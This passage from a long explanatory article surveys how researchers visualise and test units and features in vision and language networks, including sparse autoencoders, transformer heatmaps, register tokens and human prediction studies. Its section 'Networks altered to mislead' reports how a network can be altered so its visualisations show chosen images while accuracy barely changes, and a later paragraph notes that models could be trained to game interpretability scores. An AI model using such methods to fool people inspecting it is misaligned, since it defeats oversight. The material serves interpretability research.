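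The comparison was by eye and used only top images. The rotation test on AlexNet's conv5, which favoured single channels over random mixtures, scored both over a whole labelled collection. Zhou and colleagues also show how both results can be true. For some concepts, such as heads, the best random mixture had top images that looked highly consistent, but it matched the concept less well than the best single channel did over the whole collection. The difference lay further down the ranking, so it was not visible in the top images.

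Single channels may be special because a ReLU acts on each unit separately, so it treats the units' own axes differently from other directions. For example, if two units have weighted sums of 1 and −1, the ReLU turns them into 1 and 0. If the pair is first rotated clockwise by 45 degrees, the sums become 0 and −1.41, and the ReLU outputs 0 for both. Training may therefore work better when useful patterns line up with the units' axes.

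Later experiments fit this account. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) repeated the rotation test in two newer networks, at points with no activation function. Rotation did not reduce the number of interpretable units in either network, and it increased the number in ConvNeXt. Even before rotation, both networks had far fewer units that matched a concept. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports the reverse experiment. When new activation functions favoured a different set of directions, the networks' activations clustered around those directions instead.

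The question is not entirely settled. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes the conflicting findings and cites the view that the answer depends on the architecture. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that individual axes in language models carry more useful information than random ones. It also cites 2026 measurements in which the axes of convolutional networks were much closer to the best possible alignment. Szegedy and colleagues' conclusion therefore looks too strong for channels after a ReLU. Even so, a panel of top images is weak evidence on its own, and a fair test would compare it with panels for random directions in the same layer.

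### Why one unit responds to dogs and flowers

Channel 2 is polysemantic, which means it responds strongly to unrelated patterns. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a layer represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction rather than its own unit. A layer with n units can have only n directions at right angles to one another, but it can have far more that are nearly at right angles.

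Suppose the unit from the start of this section, with activations of 10 for a dog and 6 for a flower, is in a layer with a second unit, whose activations are 0 for a dog and 8 for a flower. The layer represents the flower with both units' activations, so someone who looks only at the first unit could mistake its flower response for a defect in a dog detector.

A unit can also respond to images of the same thing that look very different. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) calls such units multifaceted. Its main example is the output unit for "grocery store", which has to respond both to rows of fruit and to a shopfront seen from the car park. A single image synthesized to activate the unit tends to mix fragments of the two.

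Their method groups a unit's images before drawing anything:

1. Collect the images. For an output unit, these are the roughly 1,300 training images in its category. For a hidden unit, they are the top 2% of 50,000 validation images, or 1,000.
2. Describe each image by a layer's activations, such as the 4,096 numbers from fc7.
3. Compress these descriptions to 50 numbers and then to two, so that each image becomes a point on a plane and similar images lie close together.
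4. Divide the points into ten clusters.
5. Average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster.
6. Run activation maximisation from each average, instead of from noise.

For "grocery store", this gave separate pictures of produce, a cashier and a shopfront. For "bow tie", it separated ties on a white background from ties on people and on cats.

Clustering would find the flowers in the invented example, because the top 1,000 images include all 100 dogs and all 400 flowers. It would miss anything that appears only below the top 1,000. The user also chooses the number of clusters, so a unit that responds to one thing still gets ten clusters if the user asks for ten. The method presents ten colours of pepper the same way as ten unrelated objects, so the viewer has to decide which clusters belong together.

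### Splitting the unit itself

Clustering changes the pictures, but the unit still responds to several concepts. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) replace such a polysemantic unit with several subunits whose outputs add up exactly to the original weighted sum. They assume that a unit's responses to different concepts come from different units in the layer below.

The program collects the unit's strongest activations and, for each one, computes the contribution of every input from the layer below by multiplying the input by its weight. It then clusters the lists of contributions, choosing the number of clusters from the data, and creates one subunit per cluster. An input that matters clearly more for one cluster goes only to that cluster's subunit. The program divides the weights of the remaining inputs equally among the subunits.

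Take a unit with three inputs, for fur, petals and curved outlines, each with a weight of 1:

```
            fur   petals   curves     unit     dog subunit   flower subunit
dog          5      0        5         10          7.5            2.5
flower       0      3        3          6          1.5            4.5
```

Curves contribute half of the activation in both cases, so each subunit receives the curve input with a weight of 0.5. The dog subunit also receives the fur input, and the flower subunit also receives the petal input. The flower subunit still responds a little to dogs, but its top images are now flowers. In each row, the activations of the two subunits add up to the original activation, so the rest of the network computes what it did before.

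Bağcı and colleagues split units in DINOv2, a vision model, into two or four subunits with more coherent top images. In a separate test on a captioning model, they suppressed subunits linked to an object such as a cake. At several rates of removing that object from the caption, suppressing subunits preserved more of the other objects than suppressing the original neurons did. This result is stronger evidence for the split than the more coherent top images are.

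DUNE still begins with the strongest activations, so if it collects only the top 100 in the dog-and-flower example, it finds one cluster and no flowers. It also covers only fully connected layers and 1×1 convolutions so far, not the 3×3 filters of AlexNet's conv5. Because it treats each unit separately, subunits of different units can duplicate one another.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a concept is spread over several units, as flowers are in the two-unit example, splitting one unit can't recover it whole. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works on all the units of a layer together. It is a second network trained to rewrite the layer's activations as a few active features from a much larger learned set. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, give its two steps, where e is the list of activations at one position in the image:

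z = σ(W_enc(e − b_pre) + b_enc)

ê = W_dec z + b_pre

The encoder turns e into the feature activations z, using the weights W_enc, two biases and a function σ such as a ReLU. The decoder uses the weights W_dec to turn z into ê, a reconstruction of the original activations. Training reduces the difference between e and ê while keeping most of z at or near zero. The basic version does this by penalizing the size of the feature activations, while another version keeps only the k largest.

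Two features are enough for the dog and the flower, with all biases at 0:

```
                  unit 1   unit 2     dog feature   flower feature
dog                 10       0            10               0
flower               6       8             0              10
both in view        16       8            10              10
```

The encoder computes the dog feature as unit 1 minus 0.75 times unit 2, and the flower feature as 1.25 times unit 2. The decoder then rebuilds unit 1 as the dog feature plus 0.6 times the flower feature, and unit 2 as 0.8 times the flower feature. The flower feature is zero for dogs, so its top images are flowers. A real SAE has more features than the layer has units, so it can't separate every combination exactly. It relies on only a few concepts being present at once.

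An SAE feature can be visualised in the same ways as a channel. Running the encoder at every position of a convolutional layer gives each feature an activation map for each photograph. Ranking the photographs by the highest value in their maps gives the feature's top images. Activation maximisation can also target the feature.

In *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) drew such maps for a network trained on more than 100,000 microscope images of nerve cells from healthy people and people with Parkinson's disease. Some of the network's 512 channels were active over both mitochondria, which supply a cell with energy, and lysosomes, which break down its waste. The maps of the SAE features separated structures such as the envelope of the nucleus.

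The researchers trained several SAEs and made these clean maps with a very sparse one, which had an average of 2.9 active features per position and left 72% of the variance in the layer's activations unexplained. A version with 13.2 active features left 24% unexplained. With the sparse SAE, a simple classifier still reached 88.2% accuracy, compared with 90.3% with the original channels. Most of what the sparse SAE lost was therefore unnecessary for telling the four groups of cells apart, but a reader can't assume that the maps show everything the layer represents.

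DUNE's tests on DINOv2 put several SAEs side by side with the original units. One score measures how alike a unit's top images are. Another gives each unit a one-concept description and measures how well this predicts its activations over the whole collection, so it includes the middle of the range. The accuracy is for ImageNet, using the rebuilt activations:

| Method | Similarity of top images | Prediction over all images | Accuracy |
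|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| Basic SAE | 19.3 | 10.8 | 77.6% |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% |
| Matching pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |

The basic SAE's features had less coherent top images than the units they were meant to improve on, while the two newer designs did much better. DUNE led on both scores, though a panel of three AI judges preferred the top images from an older factorisation method with an accuracy of only 78.3%. DUNE's features were also more repeatable. Across runs on the same data, its subunits had an average similarity of 92%, compared with 87% for the archetypal SAE, which was designed to be stable.

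Some researchers doubt that the extra features are needed. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* cites a 2026 finding that circuits (connected sets of parts that do one job) traced through a language model's neurons are as sparse as circuits built from SAE features.

### A 2026 test of SAE features for images

Chiaburu and colleagues tested how well a short description of an SAE feature predicts where in an image the feature will be active. They divided each image into a 4×4 grid and had one model caption every square. For each feature, a language model read the captions and activations for five of the top ten images and named the common concept. It then used that concept to predict the activations in the squares of the other five top images and five random ones. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

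The team tested 27 combinations of three vision models, three collections of photographs and three kinds of SAE. The averages below summarise nine combinations each:

| Kind of SAE | Share of features active | Variance explained | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 50% | 93–99% | 0.26 |
| Largest k features only | 20% | 90–99% | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 89–99% | 0.35 |

The SAEs reconstructed the activations well, but the descriptions predicted them poorly, with average scores from 0.02 to 0.43 across the 27 combinations. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that people can make sense of the features. Most standard measures of SAE quality also did not agree with one another or with this score, so choosing an SAE by any one of them is risky.

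The low scores are partly due to the scoring method. A caption leaves out much of what is in a square, and the concepts the language model named were often generic. Chiaburu and colleagues say they can't tell how much of a low score comes from this chain of models. The scores do have some validity, since shuffling the captions reduced one average from 0.35 to −0.01, and in a small survey the scores correlated with people's own. The basic SAEs were also hardly sparse, with half their features active, so they are a poor test of the effect of sparsity. The matching pursuit SAEs, by far the sparsest, had the best average.

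The problem with channel 2 also affects this test, which names each concept from top images and checks it mostly on very strong or ordinary responses. A feature for dogs that also responds to flowers at 60% strength could score well, because five random images would seldom include a flower. The main results cover only SAE features, so they do not show whether the original units would have done better or worse.

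### Networks altered to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone with access to a network can also produce misleading pictures on purpose. They altered an image classifier so that the synthetic images for its output units showed patterns of their choosing, such as the Mona Lisa. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a different classifier, they made the synthetic images for all 512 channels of a layer nearly identical, with no change in accuracy.

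This is possible because synthetic images differ enough from photographs for a network to process them differently. Using real photographs is not a complete defence, since Geirhos and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which researchers manipulated those top images as well. A panel of nine depends on very few of the 50,000 photographs in a typical search, so it can change completely while the network's accuracy barely changes. The danger is greatest when an outside inspector has to rely on pictures of a network that someone else built. The researchers don't know whether such deception will ever be a realistic threat.

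They then checked an unaltered network, Inception-V1. If a synthetic image for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in each layer as photographs of cats do. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs from the same category score 1 and two from different categories score 0. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the synthetic images scored close to 0, so a synthetic cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third. The check covered one method of synthesis, from 2017, and only output units, whose categories are known. Top images are photographs, so they don't fail in this way.

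Geirhos and colleagues also prove that the images that activate a unit most and least can't guarantee an understanding of it. For example, suppose two units each take two pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The first unit has weights of 9 and 1, and the second has weights of 1 and 9. Both reach their highest activation, 10, when both pixels are white, and their lowest, 0, when both are black, so their most and least activating images are identical. But if only the first pixel is white, the first unit outputs 9 and the second outputs 1.

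The theorem generalises this. Suppose a viewer knows a unit's highest and lowest activations and the images that produce them, and uses some rule to predict its response to other images. For any such rule, there is a unit with the same extreme images and activations for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image. Always guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than half the range, so no rule can guarantee a smaller maximum error. The result holds for neural networks in general and for networks trained in the usual way. The viewer can't even be sure whether an activation is nearer the top or the bottom of the range without knowing something more, such as that the activation changes only slowly as the image changes.

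These worst-case results show that a misleading unit could always exist, not that trained networks contain many of them. They also assume that the viewer has only the two extremes of the unit's activation range. The theorem does not limit what a researcher can learn from activations in the middle of the range, results from a second collection or the effects of an ablation. Geirhos and colleagues still recommend synthetic images for exploring a network and suggesting hypotheses, though not for confirming them.

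## How are the views adapted to transformers?

Layer grids and top images developed alongside convolutional networks, but many newer models are transformers. A transformer holds a list of activations for each token, which can be a piece of text or an image patch, and passes these lists through a stack of blocks. In each block, a step called attention lets every token use information from every other token, and then a feed-forward layer processes each token separately.

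The feed-forward layer uses the same weights for every token, much as a convolutional layer uses the same filter at every position. One set of weights therefore produces a channel of activations, one per token. Papers on transformers usually call such a channel a neuron.

### From a list of patches to a map

ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, cuts a 224-pixel image into patches 16 pixels wide. Since 224 / 16 = 14, the image becomes 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each of the network's 12 feed-forward layers has 3,072 neurons. A program draws one neuron's map in four steps:

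1. Run the image and record the neuron's activation for every token.
2. Discard tokens that are not patches. Most vision transformers add a class token, which collects information for the final answer. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) leaves it out for this reason.
3. Put the remaining activations back in image order, 14 to a row. Counting from 0, patch 30 goes in row 2, column 2, because 30 = 2 × 14 + 2.
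4. Colour the cells, or enlarge the map and lay it over the image. *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers* (2023) enlarges by blending neighbouring values, then keeps only the top 5% as a mask.

With 14-pixel patches, the same image gives 16×16 cells. The second step is easy to get wrong because some models have several extra tokens. If a program drops the class token but keeps four others at the start of the list, every patch's activation shifts four cells to the right, and the last four in each row wrap onto the next row.

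Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, drew such maps for ViT-B/16. The synthetic image for one neuron in the fifth block looked like gravel. The image that activated this neuron most showed a lizard on a pebbly road, and the map was bright on almost all the rocky patches but not on the lizard. They had less success with the 768-number lists that attention works with, because the synthetic images for these were mostly unreadable fine patterns.

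### Where a response appears and what caused it

In a convolutional network, the receptive field limits which pixels can affect a unit. Attention removes that limit in the first block. For each token, it computes a weight for every token in the image, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes a weighted average of their contents. Suppose an image has only two patches, a blank wall and a dog, and one of the numbers in each list measures fur:

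```
               fur     weight on wall   weight on dog   attention output
wall patch      0           0.2              0.8               8
dog patch      10           0.9              0.1               1
```

A neuron that responds to the attention output has an activation of 8 on the wall and 1 on the dog. Its map is brightest on the wall, although the dog caused the whole response. A bright cell therefore shows where the network stores a response, but not necessarily which part of the image caused it.

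Real transformers add the attention output to what each token already holds. In this example, that would give 8 for the wall and 11 for the dog, so the dog would still be brighter. This helps explain why many maps do follow the objects in the image. *Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields* (2023) measured which pixels influence a patch and found that the patch's own pixels dominate. Other patches contributed slightly, and their contributions were more widespread in a larger model. *Vision Transformer Visualization* (2022) found that neurons on background patches also contain information about the object, but less than neurons on the object itself.

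Ghiasi and colleagues were surprised at how local the maps stayed until the last block, where a neuron that responded to shopping carts was active almost evenly across the whole image. To check what the last block does, they applied the classifier trained on the class token, unchanged, to single patches. It was right for 75.75% of ImageNet's validation images on average, compared with 84.20% for the class token. By that stage, nearly any patch, including one in a corner, holds enough information to name the main object, so a last-block map doesn't reliably show where the object is.

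Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, looked for SAE features in CLIP's image transformer that were most active in one part of an image but caused by another. One feature, which they named "Despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor. They traced that activation back through the network to input patches showing spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The feature responded only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face.

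Backward tracing can produce convincing pictures of the wrong area, as the deconvnet did, so the forward test in the same paper matters more. Han and colleagues started with a blank image, added patches one at a time, and recorded how quickly the feature's activation recovered. It recovered much faster when they added patches in the order given by the tracing than when they started with the patches where the feature had been most active.

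They also reviewed the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Mismatches were scarce before layer 9 and most common in layer 22, at about 14%. They concede that the judgements were subjective, but by this count most maps still highlight roughly the right area, even in late layers. A reader can't tell from the map alone whether it is one of the mismatches.

### Bright patches in empty backgrounds

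*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known case of misplaced information. It reports the norm of each patch token, which is the square root of the sum of its squared activations. The norm therefore combines all the neurons at one position, whereas a unit heatmap shows one neuron at every position. In the largest version of DINOv2, most patches had a norm below 100, but 2.37% exceeded 150. These outliers tended to be patches that closely resembled their neighbours, in plain areas such as a uniform background.

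Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single tokens to test what information the outliers hold. The classifiers identified a patch's position in the image 41.7% of the time from an ordinary patch token, but only 22.8% from an outlier. When classifying types of aircraft, they were correct 17.1% of the time from an ordinary patch token and 79.1% from an outlier. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large networks learn to recognise patches that add little information and reuse their tokens to store information about the whole image. A bright patch over empty sky may therefore reflect the whole image rather than the sky.

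"Vision Transformers Need Registers" gives the network somewhere else to store this information by adding a few extra tokens, called registers. These start from the same learned values for every image, take part in attention like any other token, and are discarded at the end. The outliers disappeared from all three kinds of model retrained with registers. One register was enough to clean up the maps, but the paper uses four. With registers, the score of a method that finds objects without labels rose from 35.3% to 55.4% on one collection of photographs for DINOv2, but fell from 38.8% to 37.1% for OpenCLIP.

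Registers have since become common. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that outliers returned in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without registers, and that adding four registers removed them. *ViT-5* (2026) includes registers in an updated standard design.

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* gives the clearest evidence that an outlier's position can be arbitrary. It traced the outliers to a handful of neurons. For each neuron, the researchers copied its highest activation to a patch of their choice and set its activations everywhere else to zero. This moved the outlier to the chosen patch, and they could even arrange outliers in the shape of a heart. Moving the outliers to a blank token outside the image, added after training, cleaned the maps without any retraining. Deleting the activations lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy by about 20%, so they have to be present somewhere, but not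 in any particular part of the image.

### What creates the outliers?

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, 2026) confirmed the main findings for the largest DINOv2 model, but also found outliers in some small models, so size is not the only cause. They warn against treating a map of each patch's norm as the same as a map of the class token's attention to each patch. In DINOv2-L, the second-largest version, the attention map had bright spots that were absent from the norm map.

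The choice of layer may explain that clean map. Baxevanakis and colleagues plotted the norms at the end of the last block. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, note that norms in DINOv2-L fall sharply in the last block. One block earlier, they measured average norms of 523 for outliers and 54 for ordinary background patches, so a clean map of the last layer doesn't guarantee that earlier layers are clean.

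Ma and colleagues also propose a cause. Patches can draw on the class token, which holds information about the whole image. In DINOv2-L, the future outliers began to do this unusually strongly around block 13. Their norms rose sharply only around block 17, and the class token began to concentrate on them a little later. To test whether the first step leads to the others, the team capped the weight that any patch could give the class token, using 100 photographs:

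| Highest weight allowed | Norm of outliers | Norm of ordinary background | Class token's attention on outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 523 | 54 | 28.6% |
| 0.3 | 354 | 53 | 24.7% |
| 0.2 | 289 | 52 | 21.6% |
| 0.1 | 173 | 50 | 13.9% |
| 0 | 124 | 49 | 11.5% |

The steady fall is good evidence that this route contributes. It can't be the only one, because the outliers still had two and a half times the norm of ordinary background when the route was fully closed.

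It is less clear what registers hold. In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) gave registers as well as patches to a network that reconstructs pictures from DINOv2's output. Adding the registers lowered a standard error score for generated images by 9.8%, which suggests that they carry usable information about a picture's overall appearance.

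In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) argue that registers hold high-level concepts while outliers hold background texture. Removing the five most active SAE features from the registers changed the network's output representation by 48%, compared with 0.3% for outliers. But removing the five least active register features changed it by 47%, so the meaning of the features can't account for the damage. The experiment also used the small version of DINOv2, in which Baxevanakis and colleagues found no real outliers. The patches it labels "outliers" are just the 2.37% with the highest norms, so the experiment is weak evidence about the patches that Darcet and colleagues described.

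### Colouring words

Text is one-dimensional, unlike an image, so a neuron's map is a single row. The usual display prints the text and shades each token by the neuron's activation. This approach is older than transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work from 2015 and 2016 on recurrent networks, which read a text one step at a time. Researchers inspected neurons by hand and found some that kept track of quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

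In transformers too, the token where a neuron is active may not be the token that caused the activation. In the models behind chatbots, the activation at a token can depend on that token and earlier ones, but not on later ones. If a neuron is active on the last word of "they fished from the river bank", the heatmap colours "bank", but the cause may be "river" or "fished". Replacing the earlier words one at a time and checking whether the colour changes can help find the cause, just as covering parts of a photograph does for an image model.

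The text counterpart of top images is a list of the passages that activate a neuron most. Neel Nanda's website Neuroscope, from 2022, has a page of these passages for every neuron in a range of language models. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons* does the same for a larger model, with 32 passages for each of 458,752 neurons. Each passage is 64 tokens long, with the strongest activation in the middle.

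Recent language models complicate such lists. In many of them, a neuron computes two weighted sums, x_gate and x_in, and its activation is

Swish(x_gate) × x_in, where Swish(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Swish resembles a ReLU but dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. Sums of 2 and 3 give an activation of about 5.3, while sums of −1 and −4 give a smaller but also positive activation of about 1.1. If the neuron does different jobs in the two cases, a list of its highest activations will show only the first case.

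In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) found a neuron like this in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open language model. The top passages had no obvious pattern when both sums were positive, but when both were negative (17% of the time), the strongest cases came where "again" was a likely next word, for example after "once". Their viewer therefore keeps a separate list of 16 passages for each of the four sign combinations. It also shows how often each combination occurs and gives exact values when the user points at a coloured token.

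### A whole layer against a text

An interactive version of Neuroscope colours any text the user types, but for only one neuron at a time, so it is of little help to someone who doesn't know which neuron to look at. Levoso, González and Lonsberry ran into this problem and, for a hackathon, extended the tool to plot every neuron in a layer against every token of the text (*Interactive Layerscope*).

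The result is a layer grid for language. Each token has one activation per neuron, so a neuron needs only a line of cells and not a tile. The order of the tokens is meaningful, but the order of the neurons is as arbitrary as that of the tiles for conv5. The project page, posted under the names chris-lons and victorlf4, shows layer 7 of a model reading a list of powers of 10. Three invented neurons show what a viewer might look for:

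```
             1     ,     10     ,     100     ,
neuron A     0     0      0     0       7     0
neuron B     5     5      5     5       5     5
neuron C     0    0.4     0    0.4      0    0.4
```

Nanda, one of the judges, agreed with the team that neurons with strong but sparse activations, like A, are more interesting than neurons that are active everywhere, like B. He also pointed out that some neurons generally have much higher activations than others, and suggested adjusting for this. On a shared scale, C would be nearly invisible even though it activates on every comma. He thought the tool still lacked a clear and compelling use. The plot can suggest which neurons to examine next, but a pattern in one prompt isn't enough to establish what a neuron does.

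### What current browsers show

Feature browsers now combine several of these views on one page. On Neuronpedia, the largest, a feature's page shows its top passages with coloured tokens, the output words it promotes most, and how often it is active. Users can type new text and see how the feature responds, much as they could test units with a webcam in the Deep Visualization Toolbox. In October 2026, users could search over 50 million features and other directions, from models including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. They can also run their own text through a model to find which of these respond most, and can "steer" a model by adding a feature to its activations to see how its answers change.

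Most entries on Neuronpedia are SAE features or similar learned directions, but some of its tools still show single neurons. Neuronpedia and OpenAI released a viewer for the neurons of a model trained with very few connections. The viewer shows each neuron with the channels it reads from and writes to, and carries a warning that the work is not yet fully validated.

In *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the user selects one or more patches of an image, and the program finds other images in which the same features are active. A patch's activations may hold information from elsewhere in the image, so the matches may share something that the user didn't select.

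Nobody can read millions of feature pages, so a language model writes many of Neuronpedia's labels. In the *np_max-act-logits* method, the labelling model is given the 24 tokens around each top activation and the ten output words the feature promotes most. A simpler method, *np_max-act*, omits the output words. It labelled one feature of Llama 3.1 8B "opinions, preferences, evaluations". Both methods start from the highest activations, so a label can miss a weaker second meaning, just as a panel of nine dog images can miss that a unit also responds to flowers. A user who suspects a second meaning can type a few sentences into the test box and see whether the feature responds.

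## How well do people understand units from these views?

Viewers may be unable to predict how a channel will respond to a new photograph, even when its panel of top images looks convincing. Since 2020, researchers have tested this by asking people to predict responses and counting how often they are right.

### A choice between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such test on the intermediate layers of an image classifier. They used channels of GoogLeNet, also known as Inception-V1, and each trial had three steps:

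1. The screen shows nine images that activate a channel most strongly on one side and nine that activate it least on the other. These are the reference images.
2. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one that activates the channel strongly and one that activates it weakly.
3. The participant picks the photograph that activates the channel strongly and rates their confidence from 1 to 3.

Ten people familiar with convolutional networks were right 92% of the time when the references were real photographs and 82% when they were synthetic images made with the 2017 method. With no references, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with real photographs. This surprised the researchers, who had included real photographs only as a baseline.

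Real reference images may have an unfair advantage because the two test photographs are also real. The researchers reply that people mostly want to know how a network treats natural images. That is reasonable, but synthetic images may still be better at showing what causes a response.

In a second experiment with 23 people, those with no experience of neural networks did about as well as the experts. When one strongly activating image replaced all 18 references, accuracy fell to 73% for real photographs and about 65% for synthetic images. Accuracy also varied widely between channels. For one channel, four of ten people were right with synthetic references and nine of ten with real ones, while for another channel the pattern was reversed.

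Borowski and colleagues made the test as easy as they could. With nine references on each side, the strongly activating test photograph ranked between 91st and 110th out of 50,000 by activation, and the other test photograph was among the 20 lowest. A score of 92% therefore means people can tell a channel's extremes apart.

### Predicting the effect of a cover

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people can tell which part of a photograph causes a channel's response. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated the channel, each partly covered by a square 90 pixels wide. The square was placed where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the channel more.

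People with no reference images were right 60% of the time, probably because the result often depends on whether the main object is covered. Synthetic references raised this to 68%, and real photographs and the other kinds of reference raised it to 66% or 67%. The differences between kinds of reference were too small to be meaningful. Barez and colleagues define an explanation's utility as the accuracy of people's predictions with it minus their accuracy without it. By that measure, the utility of synthetic images was 8 percentage points here, compared with about 40 for real photographs in the choice between two photographs. People can often recognise the kind of photograph a channel responds to without knowing which part of the photograph matters.

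### Nine models

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether larger networks are easier to understand. They might be, because when a layer has more channels, each channel may not have to respond to as many different things. The team repeated the choice between two photographs for nine models, which had from 6.8 million weights (GoogLeNet) to 89 million (ConvNeXt-B) and were trained on about 1 million to 400 million images. They chose 84 channels at random from each model, and 30 people judged each channel. More than 1,900 people took part, and 76,000 of their answers passed the quality checks.

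With real references, accuracy was around 80% for every model, and no model had higher accuracy than GoogLeNet, the smallest. Neither more weights nor more training images improved accuracy. Accuracy was also higher with real references than with synthetic ones in every model tested with both.

How easy channels were to understand varied far more within a model than between models. Neither how rarely a channel was active nor how sharply its activation map peaked in one place predicted which channels people would find easy.

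They then made the test harder for two versions of ResNet-50 by keeping the same references but using test photographs with less extreme activations. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates a channel more strongly than 99% of photographs do. Even so, accuracy dropped sharply with real references and came close to chance with synthetic ones. Some channels that were easy in the original test were no longer easy.

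The drop may occur because some channels respond to more than one pattern. In the earlier example of a channel that responds to dogs and, less strongly, to flowers, a photograph at the 99th percentile shows a flower, but all nine references show dogs. Zimmermann and colleagues doubt this explanation because the activations they examined tailed off smoothly, with no separate peak for a second pattern. But responses to two patterns can overlap in strength and produce a smooth curve, so their check doesn't rule it out.

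### Replacing the participants with a program

Testing how well people understand all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 channels would cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program trained on people's judgements to rate how similar two images look. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) had already proposed an automatic index of interpretability and checked it against human answers.

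For each test photograph, the program computes

d = average similarity to the strong references − average similarity to the weak references

If d₁ belongs to the strongly activating photograph and d₂ to the other, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(d₁ − d₂)))

where α sets how quickly a difference in similarity turns into certainty. The researchers chose α so that the results covered about the same range as human scores. Here is an invented trial with α = 5:

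```
                          strong refs   weak refs      d
strong test photograph        0.6          0.3        0.3
weak test photograph          0.4          0.5       -0.1
```

The difference between the two values of d is 0.4, so p = 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. A channel's machine interpretability score is the average of p over 20 trials.

The score correlated at 0.80 with people's accuracy on individual channels. Because the human answers varied randomly, even a perfect score would have reached a correlation of only about 0.82. The team also used the score to predict which untested channels in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 people would find easiest and hardest, then confirmed the predictions with 236 new participants, which is stronger evidence than a correlation with existing data.

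Zimmermann and colleagues could then score more than 70 million channels and neurons in 835 models. The models' average scores ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. The best channels scored about 0.95 in nearly every model, so the models differed mostly in their worst channels. In the models with the widest spread, a separate group of channels scored just above 0.5, which is close to guessing. A model's average is therefore a poor predictor of whether a particular channel is understandable.

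More accurate classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.54. Layers that were wide for their model tended to score higher. The researchers take this as a hint that adding channels may help more than adding layers, but they caution that wide layers may also differ in other ways, such as depth.

They also followed one ResNet-50 through training. Its average score rose to about 0.93 during the first pass through the photographs, then fell as the network became more accurate. They tentatively suggest that channels detect simple things such as colours at first and more complex things later. The network scored above chance even before training, apparently because its random filters responded to colour. A high score therefore shows that a channel's images share a visible pattern, not that the network has learned a useful concept.

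The researchers warn that designers could train models to score well while the models' workings remain hard to understand. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes a related weakness in automated scoring of text explanations, where shortcuts could inflate the scores.

### Getting the answer by elimination

A participant can pass the forced-choice test without knowing what activates the channel. Suppose the nine images that activate it least all show corn, and so does one of the two test photographs. The participant can rule out that photograph and choose the other, whatever it shows. A few participants had already described this strategy to Borowski and colleagues in 2020.

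It works because a channel's weakest images can be as consistent as its strongest. Before the ReLU, the edge filter's lowest value, −3, comes from an edge that is bright on the left and dark on the right, so the filter's nine weakest patches would all show such edges.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much elimination helps. They reran the test on two of the nine models, replacing the strongly activating references with photographs ranked around 25,000th out of 50,000. These show almost nothing about what the channel responds to, so people relying on them should have scored 50%. In the original test, the accuracies were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer:

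| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original references | 83% | 80% |
| Strong references replaced by mid-ranked ones | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 23 | 26 |

Both results in the middle row were significantly above chance, with 62 participants for ResNet-50 and 46 for ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 had the higher accuracy in the original test, but it also had a higher baseline from elimination, and ViT-B/32 exceeded its own baseline by more.

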